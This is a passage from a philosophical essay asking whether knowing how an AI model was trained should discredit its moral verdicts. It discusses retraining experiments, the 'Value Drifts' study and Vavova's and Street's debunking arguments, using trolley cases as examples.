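| What the developer changes | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all discussion of trolley cases from the pretraining text | The model was probably repeating a verdict it had read | The model can reach the verdict from other things it learned |
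| Uses raters who approve of pushing | The raters' opinions explain the verdict | The verdict probably comes from an earlier stage |
| Reverses a written principle about using people as means | The model was following its instructions | The principle was not needed for the verdict |

Repeating pretraining for a large model would be very expensive, so a developer would probably run the first experiment on small models, which may not behave like large ones. The other two experiments are cheaper. Each also needs several runs, because two training runs can differ by chance.

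*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during the training stages after pretraining. Learning from example answers largely settled those values, and later training on preferences rarely changed them. The researchers then made artificial preference data in which they could control the values, and found that different training algorithms led to different values even when the data were the same. This matters to a debunker because the choice of algorithm has no bearing on which values are right.

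Training can change a model's moral behaviour without supplying moral answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a small model for good arguments, and it began to hedge its advice much less often. Someone who saw only the finished model might have taken this firmness for moral conviction.

These experiments can establish what caused a judgment, but they are much less able to show whether that cause tracks moral truth. A developer could fill the training text with wrong sums and check whether the model still gets arithmetic right. The footbridge case has no agreed answer to check against, and a developer can't change whether pushing is wrong to see if the model's verdict changes too. Most realists think any moral truth about such cases could not have been otherwise.

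If a verdict survives many changes to a model's training, some explanations that would discredit it become less likely. For example, if ten copies trained with feedback from very different raters all condemn pushing, the raters probably aren't responsible. But all ten may have inherited the verdict from the same books. The developer could roughly estimate how strong this evidence is by running the same experiments on factual questions and checking whether answers that survive are more often correct, though the result might not carry over to ethics. Survival would also stop being informative if the developer rewarded models for it.

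### A model that debunks itself

A model can know a good deal about its own training and might apply the argument to itself. It could conclude that it should trust none of its judgments, because training produced them all and rewarded prediction and approval instead of truth. If that conclusion is right, the model has no reason to trust the argument for it, because training produced this reasoning too. The model learned from text what counts as a good argument. It also learned from philosophers' writing the premise that an off-track cause undermines a belief, and philosophers disagree about whether that premise is true.

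Human debunkers face the same difficulty. Street has extended her argument to beliefs about what counts as evidence, such as the belief that past tigers' habits are a reason to expect the next tiger to eat meat. Vavova replies that an argument this broad undermines itself, because it is supposed to give us a reason to doubt our beliefs about reasons, and we would have to rely on those beliefs to recognise it as a reason. The claim that off-track causes undermine beliefs is also an abstract philosophical claim, and explaining how people could have come to track the truth about it is no easier than explaining how they could have done so about pushing.

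The model's position is better than this suggests, because outside tests support some of its reasoning. A proof checker can confirm its logic, experiments can confirm its factual claims, and its forecasts come true or fail. The model can use these tested abilities to examine its moral judgments, for example by noticing that its verdict changes with the order of the options. But no outside test confirms the epistemic premise of a debunking argument, so the model still has to trust some of its untested philosophical judgment.

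A person who considers the model from outside can avoid some of the circularity by relying on their own beliefs about evidence. They can't avoid all of it, because many of those beliefs come from the same culture that produced the model's training text.

Developers may reward a model for calling its moral views mere products of training, because this sounds modest. The model will then make such remarks whether or not its views are well founded, so they will be as uninformative as a trained endorsement. A user who asks whether the model's opinion on the footbridge case is reliable would learn more from a specific report, such as that its verdict changed when the case mentioned "you" instead of "John".

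### Which judgments suffer most

Vavova's rule of thumb is that the more a debunking argument is meant to undermine, the weaker it is likely to be. In her example about abortion, disagreeing with Anne, who shares all your other moral views, should worry you more than disagreeing with Clarisse, a psychopath who shares none of them, because you and Anne have common ground from which to work out who is mistaken. A debunking argument likewise requires enough undisputed beliefs to show that something went wrong.

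Her example of a debunking argument that works concerns job applications. Studies found that people favoured CVs with stereotypically white names over otherwise identical CVs with stereotypically black names. Nearly everyone agrees that a name is irrelevant to whether someone can do a job. A person who learns that their own preferences fit this pattern has good reason to doubt them, even without knowing whether evolution or culture produced them.

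By this standard, a model's most discredited judgments are those that depend on something everyone considers irrelevant, such as which option came first or which training algorithm a developer used. Researchers can expose such causes by rewording the question or retraining the model, without settling any moral dispute. Judgments that training directly required are also heavily discredited. If a developer trains a model to say that it is conscious, or that it isn't, the model's statement is no evidence either way. A model's good opinion of its developer's principles also belongs in this group.

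Knowing how a model was trained discredits its verdicts on disputed cases less, but still seriously. A model's confidence that it is wrong to push someone off the footbridge may reflect the opinions of writers and raters, and nobody has shown how accurate those opinions are. Someone who already doubts human intuitions about the case has no reason to trust the model's verdict, while someone who trusts them may treat the model as a rough summary of them but shouldn't count its matching verdict as new support.

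Basic moral judgments, such as that suffering is bad, seem open to debunking because evolution and training would both have produced them whether or not they were true. But a debunker who sets them aside has little left to use as evidence that anything went wrong. People have much better grounds for keeping these judgments than for trusting a model's view of the looped-track trolley case, although those grounds come mostly from human moral experience, not from the model.

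Knowing how a model was trained does least to discredit arguments whose steps people can check for themselves. A model's training has no bearing on whether its conclusion follows from its premises, just as Marx's skin disease has no bearing on whether his reasons were good. If a model trained on bad philosophy points out that a principle about using people as means would forbid diverting the trolley on the looped track, Maya can confirm this without trusting the model. She needs to know about its training only if it adds that the principle is still true and can give no further reason.
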